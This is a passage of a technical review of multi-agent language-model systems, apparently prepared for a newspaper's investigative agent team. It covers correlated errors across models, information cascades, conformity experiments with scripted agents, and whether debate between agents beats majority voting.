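Groups with the same average correlation between pairs can differ in how often all their members fail together. Suppose three models each answer four questions. In group A, all three are wrong on the first question, and only one model is wrong on each of the others, a different one each time. In group B, all three are right on the first question, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In both groups, every model is wrong on half the questions and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But a majority vote gets three of the four questions right in group A and only one in group B.

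*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines the co-failure rate as the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No vote can be right more often than one minus this rate. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The size of this gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems.

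The form of the question also mattered. Chen took 79 graduate-level science questions on which at least one model had always picked the right option, removed the options and asked for free answers. Every model then failed on 10 of them. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, which hides a shared failure. The newspaper asks its agents open questions, such as how two people are connected, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they fail together. However, five language models graded the free answers, and errors they shared could account for some of the 10 failures.

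### What a mix of models can remove

Analysts on the newspaper's team may make the same mistake because they run on the same model, their models learned from similar data, they received the same prompt, or they read the same pages. Using several models helps most with the first cause, but it still leaves a large correlation. The correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.59 in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimates, and from 0.80 to 0.42 in one of Chen's tests, which used models of similar quality.

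Models' judgements may be correlated because the models are trained in similar ways. Spiro suggests that different companies train on much the same public internet and use similar human feedback and architectures, but the study can't separate these influences. Using models from different companies does not seem to reduce the correlation much. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so most of the agreement also exists between models from different companies. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 within model families and 0.39 across them, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

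Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge the same claims, which is close to the newspaper's idea of reporting only links that two detectors both flag. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, then:

rate at which both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

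Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five datasets. To compare families, they used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it only lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The reduction was small because these models accepted roughly one false claim in five, and at that error rate two models will often be wrong together by chance.

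The same reduction in correlation would matter more to the newspaper, because its detectors rarely make errors. If those errors were independent, as in the earlier example, only about 2 false links would pass both detectors, and 90% of the joint reports would be right. About 73 false links would pass at a correlation of 0.36 and about 53 at 0.26, so switching to a different family would raise the share of correct joint reports only from 20% to 25%.

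Using different models does not prevent an error if the prompt leads all of them to make it. In Ishikawa and colleagues' number series, five different models explained regularities in random numbers, and adding one sentence to the prompt stopped most of them. Kohli found that rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. But all nine judges received the same wording each time, so these results do not show what would happen if each judge had a different prompt.

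Fortuna and Bertalanič gave different agents different ways of breaking down a problem. The agent team's error fell by 4.6%, which could be chance once they allowed for the number of things they had tried. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 22% if they were in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10% and 6%.

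### Five agents, one document

An agent running on a different model will probably still be misled if it reads the same misleading article as the others. Bara tested the effect of shared documents by having agents running on one small model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate each company's revenue. Bara then combined the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report on one memo, the range contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, the range was so narrow that it contained the true revenue only 26% of the time.

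Sixteen reports on one memo gave a range that was right 40% of the time, while sixteen reports on sixteen separate memos gave one that was right 93% of the time. Both sets had the same number of reports and used the same model, so the number of agents did not cause the lower accuracy. The improvement may be smaller in open-source work. Bara chose fictional companies so that the model would have no beliefs about them, and nothing would make its reading errors on one memo recur on the next. A model that reads too much into trade fairs would make the same mistake with every document that mentions one.

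Agents that read the same material may make the same mistake, and a reviewer with access to the evidence may not correct it. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports experiments in which agents read a shared feed. The group accepted rumours more than half the time, both under a majority vote and when a judge could see the original material. Separate pages may also all repeat one human source, a problem human analysts knew about long before language models existed.

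### When combining helped

Agents running on the same model can forecast better together when they read different documents. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, forecast 250 questions from a prediction market. All three received the same half of the documents, and each remaining document went to only one agent. The agents then discussed the question, citing their documents. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), was 0.165 with the documents divided this way and 0.182 when every agent read all of them. On 231 questions from another source, the scores were 0.221 and 0.243.

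Dividing the documents among the agents improved results by about 9% on both sets. Li and colleagues report headline improvements of 13% and 18%, but these include a correction for overconfidence that the agents with identical documents did not receive. On the first set, agents that all read everything matched the 0.165 scored by agents with divided documents if they exchanged only their reasons and not their probabilities, perhaps because they had no numbers to copy. On the second set, dividing the documents still gave better results.

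Mixing models helps mainly when they are about equally good. Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the best of them. The mixed group was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average, and was ahead in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be chance. Chen also formed every possible group of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On average, the vote scored 2 points below the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar pattern for estimates. Mixing five similar models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used a single model, but the mix was no better than a team using only its best member.

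The newspaper could find out how correlated its own analysts' errors are by giving them pairs of people whose connection, or lack of one, it had already established by other means, and counting how often the analysts were wrong together. Comparing their reports with one another would not be enough. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) points out that such comparisons show how agents' biases differ, but not the bias they share. If every analyst overrates trade fairs to the same degree, their reports will look consistent.

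## How does a wrong judgement spread when agents see each other's answers?

So far, the newspaper's analysts have judged each pair of people without knowing what their colleagues concluded. But in many systems, an agent reads earlier answers before giving its own. A mistake can then spread through the team even if every member reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a simple model in which people make the same decision one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones chose but not why. An information cascade begins when it is best for the next person to ignore their own evidence and follow the earlier choices.

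Suppose the newspaper's analysts take turns saying whether a board member and a director are linked. Before anyone sees a clue, the chance of a link is 50%. Each analyst has a private clue that points to the correct answer 70% of the time, and announces a verdict but not the clue behind it.

1. The first analyst follows its clue.
2. If the second analyst's clue agrees with the first verdict, it repeats that verdict. If not, the two clues cancel out and it tosses a coin.
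3. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third analyst is in the same position as the first. If they match, it repeats them whatever its own clue suggests, because two matching verdicts are better evidence than one clue.

Once the third analyst ignores its clue, its verdict tells the fourth nothing new, so the fourth does the same, and so does everyone after it. The first two verdicts have these probabilities:

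both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195

both right: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595

different: 0.21

Different verdicts restart the process, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A single analyst would be wrong 30% of the time, so the team does only slightly better, and adding a hundred analysts to the end of the chain would not help. A majority vote of 11 analysts who decided independently would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

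The cascade also looks far more convincing than it is. If all 11 analysts give the same verdict in turn, the odds that they are right are still about 3 to 1, because only the first two verdicts carry any information. A coordinator that treated the verdicts as independent would calculate odds of (0.7/0.3)¹¹, or about 11,000 to 1.

Cascades are fragile, though. If somebody publishes one more clue of the same quality that contradicts the cascade, the next analyst whose private clue also contradicts it will stop following the others. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used this fragility to explain why fads can end abruptly.

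In this model, learning from others leads to a cascade only because analysts pass on their verdicts without their evidence. If each analyst also passed on its clue, later ones could weigh all the clues and no cascade would form. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), describes outcomes ranging from efficient pooling of information to a complete halt in learning.

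### Colleagues who all agree

The cascade model assumes ideal reasoners, which language models are not, so researchers have tested how language models react to other agents' answers. Most of these tests adapt Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. The real participants gave the same wrong answer about 32% of the time. In the versions for language models, the researchers write the other agents' answers in advance, and only one model responds.

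Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a test called BenchForm from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions and gave it to 11 models. Each model answered the questions alone and then in four situations with six scripted colleagues:

- The colleagues all give the right answer.
- The colleagues all give the same wrong answer.
- The colleagues answer earlier questions correctly and then all get the current one wrong ("Trust").
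- The colleagues answer earlier questions wrongly and then all get the current one right ("Doubt").

Weng and colleagues define the conformity rate as the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone but incorrectly in a group. For the largest model in each of five series, the rate averaged 23.5% when the other agents answered wrongly, 31.3% in the Trust condition and 47.2% in the Doubt condition. GPT-4o's rates were 24.4%, 37.9% and 26.6%, respectively.

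Under Doubt, the models abandoned a right answer that their colleagues shared, so the Doubt figure does not measure conformity, which this report defines as changing an answer towards what others say. Abandoning the answer may be rational, since someone who has watched six people get several questions wrong has some reason to avoid whatever they choose next. All these rates count any wrong answer, not just the one the colleagues gave, so they include some changes that would have happened by chance.

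Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. A system prompt describing the model as an independent thinker raised the share of initially right answers that survived both Trust and Doubt from 29% to 40% for Llama and from 58% to 69% for Qwen. A follow-up message asking the model to double-check its answer raised Llama's share to 69% and cut its conformity rate under Trust from 44% to 23%. But Qwen's conformity rate under Trust rose from 31% to 45%, because when it reconsidered, it often dropped its own answer and joined the majority.

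Asking a model whether it has copied other agents does not seem to be a reliable way to find out. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers that had changed after they saw other agents' answers. Llama's replies acknowledged being influenced in 63% of its cases, and Qwen's in only 3%.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

A team of agents might still benefit from conformity if right answers spread as easily as wrong ones. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested this on four small open models with 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read the answers of six scripted agents, which gave no reasons, and answered again. In the mixed condition, three of the scripted agents gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

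| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed colleagues | Right answers abandoned: all six wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed colleagues | Wrong answers corrected: all six right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4% | 96% | 56% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 52% | 61% | 24% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 18% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 80% | 44% | 59% |
| All four | 16% | 63% | 33% | 52% |

Unanimously wrong colleagues raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while unanimously right colleagues raised the rate of helpful changes by only 19. This comparison exaggerates the difference, partly because the right answer already had three votes in the mixed condition, which makes six right votes a smaller step than six wrong ones. The questions that a model first got wrong were also probably harder. The rates under unanimity, 63% for harmful changes and 52% for helpful ones,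 are a fairer comparison. Qwen followed its colleagues almost every time, whether they were right or wrong.

Being asked again also led the models to change some answers on its own. The models changed 25% of their answers even when all six colleagues said they were unsure.

A less noticeable result may matter more for false links. When a model's first answer was wrong and its colleagues agreed on a different wrong answer, it switched to theirs 57% of the time. It ended up on that same answer only about 20% of the time when the colleagues did not agree on a wrong one. If four of the newspaper's analysts suspect four different connections, the coordinator can see that something is wrong, but if they all read the same note and settle on one connection, it looks like a finding. The models did not become more confident when they adopted a unanimous group's answer, so an agent may change its vote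 without being convinced.

When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful changes of answer from 64% to 37%, but it also made models less likely to accept correction. Asking models to reflect and revise cut harmful changes to 41% and helpful ones from 53% to 33%, mostly because models went back to their first answer.

### Who the colleagues are

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found much less conformity. It tested 12 open models on nine kinds of multiple-choice task, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly alone. The models then saw seven scripted colleagues give the same wrong answer, and adopted it 13.3% of the time on average. Qwen2.5 7B adopted at most 17% of the wrong answers in this study, though it abandoned 96% of its right answers in Qu and colleagues' experiment.

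A conformity rate therefore applies only to a model in a particular set-up. Qu and colleagues left the model's first answer in the conversation and asked it to reconsider, which might itself suggest that the answer was wrong. Soffer and colleagues started a new conversation and told the model to be "precise and confident". The two studies also used different questions and counted conformity differently.

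In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. Parameter count, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion, did not significantly predict conformity. But larger models solved more of the tasks, and those with at least 27 billion parameters rarely conformed. Step-by-step reasoning halved the average conformity rate, to 6.7%.

Soffer et al. also varied the identity of the model's colleagues. In one version, they told the model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and that its colleagues belonged to Group Blue or Group Green. The model adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Blue and 4.2% when it came from Green. The rate was 17.4% when the colleagues were AI assistants and 11.8% when they were human. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these differences.

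Labels that suggest authority also influenced models. When Soffer et al. presented the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited, conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6%. It fell to 6.2% when they presented the majority as lacking that credential. In Qu et al.'s mixed condition, giving one colleague a title such as "team leader" raised harmful changes from 16% to 21% and slightly lowered helpful ones. When Qu et al. increased the number of titled colleagues from one to five, models switched to those colleagues' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But each added title also added a vote for that answer, so this result does not separate the effect of status from the effect of numbers.

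These results suggest that in a team with a coordinator, a lead investigator and a senior analyst, agents may be more likely to believe a false link because of the job title of the agent that proposes it.

### One dissenter

Soffer and colleagues found that having one agent disagree with the majority did not protect the average model from conforming. When one other agent gave the right answer and there were no group labels, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference that could be chance. Asch's experiments with people suggest this protection for teams of agents, because a single group member who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

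The average combines opposite changes in larger and smaller models. Conformity fell slightly, from 7.1% to 6.0%, among models with at least 27 billion parameters, but rose from 10.4% to 13.5% among those with 7 to 14 billion. The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer only when the allies were close to outnumbering the others. Weng and colleagues also saw mixed results. One dissenter sharply reduced Llama 3 70B's conformity, but Qwen2 72B's conformity rose under Trust.

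A correct ally from outside the group could even increase conformity. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, adding a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. With an AI majority, the rate was 20.0% with one human ally and 17.4% without. The second difference is small, but a reporter who objects to a link that several agents have endorsed may not persuade the next agent.

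### When is it sensible to follow the others?

An agent that adopts a wrong answer has not necessarily reasoned badly. Take a question with four options, and suppose that an agent is right 90% of the time, its colleagues are right 60% of the time, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other options. The weight of an answer is how much more likely it is to be right than any one of the others:

the agent's own answer: 0.9 / (0.1/3) = 27

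one colleague's answer: 0.6 / (0.4/3) = 4.5

three independent colleagues who agree: 4.5³ = 91

Three independent colleagues should therefore change the agent's mind, although each is much less reliable than the agent. If six colleagues merely copied one another, their shared answer would have a weight of only 4.5, and the agent should keep its own. Agents that run on the same model fall between these two cases because their errors are correlated. The models in these experiments could not tell how independent their colleagues were, and nobody told them that the answers were scripted, so some of the "harmful" changes may have been reasonable responses to misleading evidence.

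Following colleagues who have been right before, as under Trust, is also a reasonable habit. But a colleague's assignment to Blue or Green should not affect how much weight its answer gets, because the assignment is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The effect of the colour groups is therefore the clearest evidence that models do more than learn sensibly from others.

Some tasks require agents to rely on one another. In *Flag Game* (2026), an experiment by Liza Pavlova and Hidenori Tanaka of NTT Research, each agent sees a small piece of a country's flag, and the group has to name the country. A plain red piece could come from dozens of flags, so an agent that ignored the other agents would usually have to guess. Changing only the instructions for interpreting the other agents' reports raised the weight that the group's final answers put on the right country from 0.54 to 0.81.

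### Who can see whose answers

An agent may read all the other agents' answers, only a few of them, or none until a coordinator has combined them. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared such arrangements in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using teams of seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. The agents ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent gave a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. In most arrangements, the agents then read other agents' reports and answered again, for up to ten rounds.

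Teams with more connections between agents generally did better. A single GPT-4o judged 70% of the claims correctly. At the best setting, a team of seven judged 79% correctly when each agent read two neighbours' reports, and 85% when each read all the others' reports. The fully connected team also reached agreement faster, after 3.4 rounds instead of 5.1. The standard errors may be as large as 9 percentage points, so the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements could be due to chance. Han and colleagues compared the teams with a single model but not with a vote among seven agents working independently, which might have produced some of the same gain.

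The fully connected teams also made more errors with high confidence. In one case that Han and colleagues describe, seven agents judged the false claim that spiders run towards people for protection when they sense danger. Four correctly rejected it at first, one because spiders generally avoid humans. The other three accepted it, arguing for example that a spider might take shelter near any large object. By the third round all seven accepted the claim, and their average confidence had risen from 0.59 to 0.75. One agent wrote, "Network agreement justifies the conclusion." Another, which had earlier said that spiders avoid humans, now wrote that running to the nearest cover explained the behaviour.

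Between the rounds, the agents had read a plausible story several times but had found no new evidence, so this is a small example of collective apophenia.

The reasons that the agents exchanged probably led the group to the wrong verdict, so sharing reasons as well as verdicts doesn't guarantee that a group will avoid a false consensus. Han and colleagues did build some conformity into their system, in which a formula calculates each agent's next verdict by averaging its own answer with its neighbours', weighted by confidence. But the four agents that rejected the claim were in the majority and were also slightly more confident, so whatever weight the formula gave to neighbours, the first set of answers would have either preserved the disagreement or moved agents towards the right verdict.

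With a coordinator, the result depended mostly on the coordinator's model. A GPT-4o coordinator was right 82% of the time with a team split evenly between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, while a GPT-3.5 coordinator with a similarly mixed team was right 77% of the time. The GPT-3.5 coordinator's verdict matched 81% of the answers from GPT-3.5 agents but only 69% of those from GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate. Han and colleagues interpret this as a preference for familiar reasoning, but it could also happen because copies of the same model make the same errors.

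### Larger groups

A larger team can collect more evidence, but its members may not be able to use it. In *Flag Game*, accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell. Pavlova and Tanaka had expected it to level off, according to Engelland (2026) in *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*. With 64 agents, a group looking at the French flag could split into a camp that said France and a camp that said Peru. Pavlova thinks this happened because each agent heard only a few others at a time, mostly ones that already agreed with it. The group never agreed, so it was not overconfident as a whole, but a coordinator that heard only from the Peru camp would see unanimous support for the wrong answer.

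In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of group size in a game without right answers. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Flint and colleagues measured how likely four models were to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents.

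The groups nearly always settled on one word, and their choice became more predictable as they grew. A single GPT-4o agent had almost no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Interaction sometimes reversed a preference. A single Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

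The game rewards agents for matching and gives them no evidence to weigh, so we can learn little from it about how often a team would accept a false link. But it does show that a large group can reach the same conclusion every time for reasons unrelated to the truth. If the newspaper ran its whole team five times and got the same link each time, that would be weak confirmation, and testing one agent alone might not reveal the bias behind the agreement.

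### When a guess becomes a premise

Later agents may never see that a link began as a guess. For example, an analyst writes that two people "may know each other" from a trade fair, the coordinator lists them as "associates", and the report writer says that one of them, a board member, should have declared an interest. That conclusion depends on the trade fair but doesn't mention it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how errors spread through six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim if it repeats the claim or if its conclusion depends on it. The teams were better at filtering out isolated mistakes than mistakes that later agents reused as context. Over several rounds, small inaccuracies could become a consensus that was difficult to reverse. In general, an error spreads if agents adopt it faster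 than they drop it, and it spreads more easily through a central agent that many others read. The wording changes as an error spreads, so it is hard to trace a final error back to its origin.

### From multiple choice to link finding

Most of the conformity figures come from multiple-choice questions with scripted colleagues. This design is useful because it gives researchers a known right answer and control over what the model reads. But the newspaper's analysts would work under different conditions, some of which would probably make copying more likely.

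In a multiple-choice question, the model sees every option before it learns what its colleagues think. But an analyst that faces 19,900 pairs of people may never have considered a particular pair until a colleague's note mentions it. The note then affects what the analyst looks for, as well as adding a vote. The evidence for a link is also usually ambiguous, and Soffer and colleagues found that models conformed most when they were least sure of the answer.

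Other differences could reduce copying. Real colleagues can give reasons and cite documents, and an analyst with a search tool can open those documents and check them. The models in the scripted experiments could check an answer only against their own reasoning. Analysts can also report that they found no link, which is the right answer for nearly every pair, whereas a multiple-choice test usually forces a choice between specific claims.

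Experiments with live agents are closer to real teamwork, but they leave the question open. In *CONCAT*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that after reading colleagues' answers, agents solving school-level maths problems changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. However, agents that start out mostly right have more right answers to change, which may explain some of the difference. Han and colleagues' fact-checking task is the closest to open-source analysis because the agents judged real claims and exchanged reasons, but they did not choose the claims themselves and could answer only "true" or "false".

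Another limitation is that the models in the scripted and fact-checking experiments date from early 2025 or before, and many are small. Newer models solve more of these questions, so they should conform less on them. They may not conform less on a question as uncertain as whether two people at a trade fair know each other.

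## Does debate between agents correct a shared error?

In most of the conformity experiments, an agent saw which answers its colleagues gave but not why. Multi-agent debate also gives it their reasons. A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. Each agent reads the others' responses and answers again.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
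4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the group's answer.

Du, Li and colleagues popularized the procedure in 2023 with *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They hoped that agents would find flaws in one another's reasoning, and their early results were encouraging. But when a debate ends in a vote, any improvement could come from the discussion, the vote or both. Researchers have to compare the debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers to find out what the discussion adds.

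### Debate compared with a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote* with five copies of the same model. They used seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and judgements about chatbot replies. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72% | 62% |
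| Debate, two rounds | 74% | 69% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71% | 68% |
| Debate, five rounds | 71% | 68% |
| Majority vote without debate | 77% | 72% |

Voting gave most of the improvement over a single agent, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But the size of voting's lead over debate depends heavily on the arithmetic benchmark, where voting among Qwen agents was right 99% of the time and two-round debate 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, Qwen averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. For Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points on those six.

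A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, did about equally well with debate and voting on the two benchmarks used to test it. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored higher than voting on the medical questions (84% against 82%). On school mathematics, these agents scored 80% with debate and 94% with voting. All these models date from 2024.

### Why debate can leave the average unchanged

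Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of debate. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. The agent then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each agent picks the right answer with probability 3/5, so on average the group gives three right answers and two wrong ones:

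expected weights after one round: 3 + 3 = 6 for the right answer, 2 + 2 = 4 for the wrong one

expected belief in the right answer: 6/10 = 0.6, the same as before

Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round, as long as an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The agents' belief can still rise or fall in a particular debate. If all five agents answer correctly in the first round, their belief rises to 8/10, and if only one does, it falls to 4/10.

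In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time. If the agents debate for one round and vote on their new answers, the vote is right 67% of the time. The debate makes the vote slightly less accurate because the same five first answers push all the agents in the same direction.

Voting favors the answer that agents are most likely to give, even if it is wrong. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time and all their errors fall on one wrong answer, the majority is right only about 32% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, the most common answer is right about 51% of the time (breaking ties at random). Voting therefore works much better when errors are scattered than when they are shared. When the newspaper's analysts vote on whether a link exists, their errors can't be scattered, because a yes-or-no question has only one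 wrong answer.

If the analysts all overrate trade fairs and give "no link" a 40% chance when it is the correct answer, a debate of this kind would leave that belief at 40% on average, and a vote would then make the error more likely.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a proof has the same influence as a guess. It therefore gives a neutral baseline for debate, but it can't show that real arguments have no effect. Real debates can also do worse than the baseline. After three rounds, debates between Qwen agents on arithmetic gave the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a single agent.

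To estimate how much a better debate could achieve, Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy rose from 71% to 83% after five rounds, but nobody could use this method in practice because it requires the answer key. When agents instead copied the majority 30% of the time, the average reached at most 76%, slightly below the plain vote. Copying the majority also can't help when the majority shares the error.

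### When one good argument outweighs four votes

*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that every answer counts equally. In its model, an agent treats each response as evidence about an underlying idea, and the better a response fits one idea than another, the more influence it has. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set out their theory beside that of Choi and colleagues.

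Suppose four agents give responses that fit a misconception twice as well as the truth, and a fifth gives an explanation that fits the truth 20 times as well as the misconception. Starting from even odds:

odds in favour of the truth: 20 / (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) = 20/16, or 1.25 to 1

When one agent starts with the truth and the other four start with the misconception, the calculation slightly favours the truth, although a vote would choose the misconception. Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat voting under certain conditions, mainly that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. If all five agents start with the misconception, the same calculation gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the misconception. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) draws the same distinction between diverse responses, which can strengthen a correct hypothesis, and correlated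 ones, which can entrench a shared misconception.

Yoa and colleagues drop the assumption that an agent's belief equals the average of the other agents' beliefs. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults other agents only if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest uncertainty. One agent challenges the answer, another then offers support, and the leader decides. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, the system solved 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote among seven answers and 74.8% for an ordinary debate. It generated about a fifth as much text as the vote. With GPT-4.1 mini, all the methods scored within about one percentage point of each other.

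This saves effort on easy questions, but the leader gets no help when it is confidently wrong. Among the answers in which every key word had a probability of at least 99%, about 1 in 7 was wrong.

### Different starting answers and stated confidence

A debate is more likely to reach the right answer if at least one agent proposes it at the start. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sampled ten answers from a model and started the debate with the five that differed most from one another. Their method drops the assumption that the starting answers are a random sample but keeps the rule for updating beliefs. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91%.

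Variety also brings in more wrong answers. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the method picks two right answers and all three wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. To prove that variety helps, Zhu and colleagues assume that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. In their tests on two small models, debates with varied starting answers beat a majority vote in 11 of 16 comparisons.

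Zhu and colleagues also trained the models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. This drops the assumption that all answers have equal weight. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises over the rounds of debate, provided that more confident answers are more often right.

The earlier example shows why this condition matters. Suppose a right answer adds 1.2 to its weight and a wrong one adds 0.8. One round then raises the expected belief in the right answer from 0.60 to 0.64. If the agents are instead more confident when they are wrong, so the two numbers swap, the expected belief falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

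Confidence helped in the experiments, where the trained models' debates beat a vote by the untrained models in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Llama. Learning to combine answers doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because models trained to do so without the confidence reward usually did worse. But the tests used questions with known answers. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 rated coincidences almost as highly as proven links, so an agent's confidence might not help much in telling false links from real ones.

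### Training agents to criticise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, drop the assumption that agents only count answers. In their version of the model, an agent also examines the arguments itself and adds some weight according to this "private critique". Suppose the critique adds a weight of 1, which goes to the right answer 80% of the time. In the earlier example, the expected belief becomes:

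(3 + 3 + 0.8) / (5 + 5 + 1) = 6.8/11 = 0.62

If the critique favours the right answer only 40% of the time, as it might when the critic shares the error, the belief drops to 0.58.

Liu and colleagues trained models to make better critiques. A model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own conflicting solutions and answered again, and the training rewarded correct answers. For Qwen3 8B with ordinary training, one round of debate scored 0.6 points lower than a vote on the first answers. With debate training, debate scored 4.9 points higher than the vote (61.6% against 56.7%). These scores are averages over four mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 problems each.

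Even a good critic helps less with each further round. The agents' accumulated weights grow, so each new critique has less effect. The agents' answers also become more alike as they read the same discussion, which lowers the effective number of votes. On three of Liu and colleagues' four tests, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

The training depends on automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. A newspaper could provide such checks only for links its reporters had already settled. Training a critic on mathematics may not make it any better at judging a photograph from a trade fair.

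### Can agents recognise a right answer that most of them reject?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, question the assumption that an argument for the right answer is no more persuasive than one for a wrong answer. They divide debate's effect into three parts:

gain over voting = (share of questions with a right minority answer × recovery rate) + (share with no right answer × discovery rate) − (share where the vote was right × damage rate)

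In one test, four agents built from Qwen3 4B answered 300 general-knowledge questions. Their first vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. Debate could therefore correct the vote on up to 11.7% of the questions using answers the agents already had. If it corrected half of these but also changed about 8% of the vote's correct answers to wrong ones, there would be no net gain.

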